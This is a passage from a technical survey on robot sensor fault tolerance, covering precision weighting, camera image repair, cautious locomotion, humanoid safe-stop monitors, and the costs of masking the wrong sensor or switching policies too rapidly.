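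The first joint's encoder froze eight seconds into the test, while a camera kept measuring the hand's position. The mean squared error of the estimated joint position was 0.0036 without fault tolerance, 0.000054 with learned precision, and 0.000006 with a conventional detector that removed the faulty encoder. Removing the sensor is more accurate when the diagnosis is right, but the detector needed a threshold calculated from healthy data. Learned precision needs no threshold, but it also doesn't raise an alarm, so a maintenance crew would not know about the broken encoder. Baioumy and colleagues suggest adding a separate detector if someone needs to be told.

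The controller may reduce the wrong sensor's weight. If it gives the encoder far more weight than the camera, its estimate stays close to the encoder's frozen value, and the camera appears to have the larger error. In this test the arm also had velocity sensors, whose readings were inconsistent with a frozen position whenever the joint moved. A slowly drifting encoder with fewer independent checks would be harder to identify.

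### Repairing the images

Repair lets the robot keep its existing policy. *LIBERO-MAX* tested repair on X-VLA, a policy for robot arms. In 300 simulated cases, noise and black rectangles appeared in the camera images during the task, with the rectangles covering 8% or 16% of each image. Each case ran with and without the corruption under each of three treatments, for 1,800 runs in total.

The repair filled in the black areas from the surrounding pixels and then smoothed the noise. One version repaired all images. The other first estimated the noise and the covered area, and repaired an image only if either estimate exceeded its limit. It had no access to clean images or to the time of the fault.

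| Treatment | Success without added corruption | Success with added corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Constant repair | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Repair only when image quality is poor | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Selective repair raised the success rate with corrupted images by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3). The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.002). Repair turned 33 failures into successes, but it also turned 12 successes into failures, about one in ten of the corrupted cases that the policy had solved without repair. Most of the drop in success caused by the corruption remained.

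The quality check did not clearly improve on constant repair, since the two differed by only 0.3 points and constant repair did no measurable harm to uncorrupted runs. The check mainly saved time. Processing took an average of 9 milliseconds in uncorrupted runs and 49 milliseconds in corrupted ones. Those times are acceptable for X-VLA, which plans 30 actions at a time, but a walking policy running at 50 Hz has only 20 milliseconds per step.

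This method suits damage that is visible in a single image. A frozen image would pass the check because its quality is normal. If mud on the lens hides an obstacle, no filter can restore that part of the image.

### Slowing down and stopping

If a robot detects a fault but cannot identify the sensor responsible, acting cautiously is often better than guessing. In *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, Brunner, Miki and colleagues used an ensemble combined with Monte Carlo dropout to make the four-legged ANYmal robot more cautious. The networks reconstruct the terrain from noisy measurements, and the policy receives the total variance of their reconstructions as an extra input. The ensemble's output therefore changes the robot's behaviour directly, without raising an alarm or identifying a faulty sensor.

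The policy first learned to imitate a teacher that had perfect information, so it saw no examples of caution. It was then trained further with reinforcement learning on terrain that included obstacles the robot could not cross, and learned to slow down, take smaller steps or back away when the variance was high. In simulation, it avoided a noisy region at lower noise levels than a policy without the variance input did.

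On the real robot, Brunner and colleagues covered the front depth camera with tape. The robot would not walk forward until its side cameras had seen the ground ahead, and it would not step off a box whose edges it could not see. These demonstrations show that the robot is cautious, but they do not measure how often that caution is unnecessary. In the simulated test the ground was flat, so every stop was unnecessary. A useful evaluation would count both the falls the robot avoids by being cautious and the safe paths it rejects.

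Sometimes a policy becomes cautious without special training. In simulated tests in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), removing points from the depth data did not reduce success and occasionally improved it slightly, perhaps because the policy moved more carefully. With the upper front camera disabled, the robot still handled most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles.

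Stopping is the last resort for most machines, and it is simple for an ordinary factory arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that such an arm reaches a safe state when it loses power, and that manufacturers can certify this today. A walking humanoid that lost power would fall, as Cassie did when Peri and colleagues cut its motor power. A humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires a working controller and has no certified procedure yet.

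*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a set of states from which a given stopping controller can bring the robot safely to rest. The robot should stay within this set while it works, because a stop command can come at any time.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy for the G1 and two networks that predict whether a stop will succeed. One network predicts the probability of success from the outcomes of earlier stops. The other estimates how close the robot will come to a dangerous height or tilt before it stands still. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks indicate that it will succeed for several consecutive steps. Otherwise, the motors only damp the joints' movement so that the robot falls less violently.

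In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement and failed from the other 6,391. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 m/s but became unreliable between about 2 and 3 m/s. In another simulated test, Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of each of 59 movements. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials on movements with a low danger score and in 45 of 50 trials on those with a high score.

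The approval check was strict, wrongly approving 3.89% of the states from which the stop would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same starting states, the check must also have rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped. Each of those rejections would make the robot fall unnecessarily, so the choice of limits depends on how much damage a damped fall causes.

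The stopping policy uses no camera, so it is suitable after a camera alarm. But it reads the gyroscope, the direction of gravity and the joint encoders, so after a gyroscope alarm the robot would rely on the suspect sensor to stop. The stopping policy therefore needs its own masked training and fault-injection tests.

These results favour a two-stage response. When an alarm is first raised and still uncertain, the robot slows to a speed from which it can reliably stop, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It stops only if the evidence grows stronger or the remaining sensors are insufficient.

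### When the response does the damage

Masking the wrong sensor can be worse than doing nothing. In the earlier example, two sensors measure the same quantity with equal noise. The policy multiplies each reading by 0.44, or by 0.8 if only one sensor remains. A bias of 1.0 in one sensor therefore causes an error of 0.44 in the command. Masking the faulty sensor removes this error, but masking the healthy one raises it to 0.8.

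The average squared error, including noise, is 0.31 with no response, 0.20 after masking the right sensor and 0.84 after masking the wrong one. Masking therefore reduces this error only if the diagnosis is right at least 83% of the time. For a very large bias, the threshold falls to about 69%. Ziegler and colleagues' surrogate identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 faults, or 73%, which would justify masking in this example only for large biases. When the diagnosis is less certain, slowing down is the better first response, because it does not depend on knowing which sensor has failed.

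Switching rapidly between policies is dangerous even when both work. Each may have its own rhythm and posture, so frequent switches can leave a stride unfinished. In VB-Com, the robot reached 81.9% of its goals when the estimators were trained to predict returns over 50 time steps and each switch lasted equally long. It reached only 59.6% when both periods were one time step. VB-Com also blocks switching while the joints are moving fast.

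Setting separate limits for closing and reopening a gate also reduces switching. *PROOF* closes its gate when the camera's reliability score falls below 0.5 and reopens it only when the score reaches 0.8. If the score runs 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.48, 0.70, a single limit of 0.5 would cause four switches, whereas PROOF's rule causes one.

The same rule can delay the robot's return to a recovered sensor. If RENet's trust value had to rise from zero to 0.8, it would take 16 good checks, or 1.6 seconds at 10 Hz. This delay is harmless on a lawn but could matter when the robot is just before a gap.

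A robot may also never resume using a healthy sensor if it stops checking that sensor after masking it. RENet avoids this problem because its autoencoder keeps checking the images while the robot walks without them. Ferrell's six-legged robot Hannibal also kept testing sensors it had excluded from voting.

Even if the detector keeps checking a sensor after an alarm, it may not recognize that the sensor has recovered. The robot's own estimate drifts during a long outage, so a recovered sensor can appear wrong. The detector should therefore tolerate a larger difference the longer the outage lasts. The fallback policy may also move the robot differently from the normal one, which keeps the residuals high. Calibration runs with the fallback policy are needed to set the residual limit for returning to normal operation.

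Some sensors should not be restored automatically after a fault. A loose connector can work for a minute and fail again at the next hard step. A reasonable rule is to restore a sensor after one short fault, require a longer healthy period after the second, and leave it masked after the third until someone inspects it.
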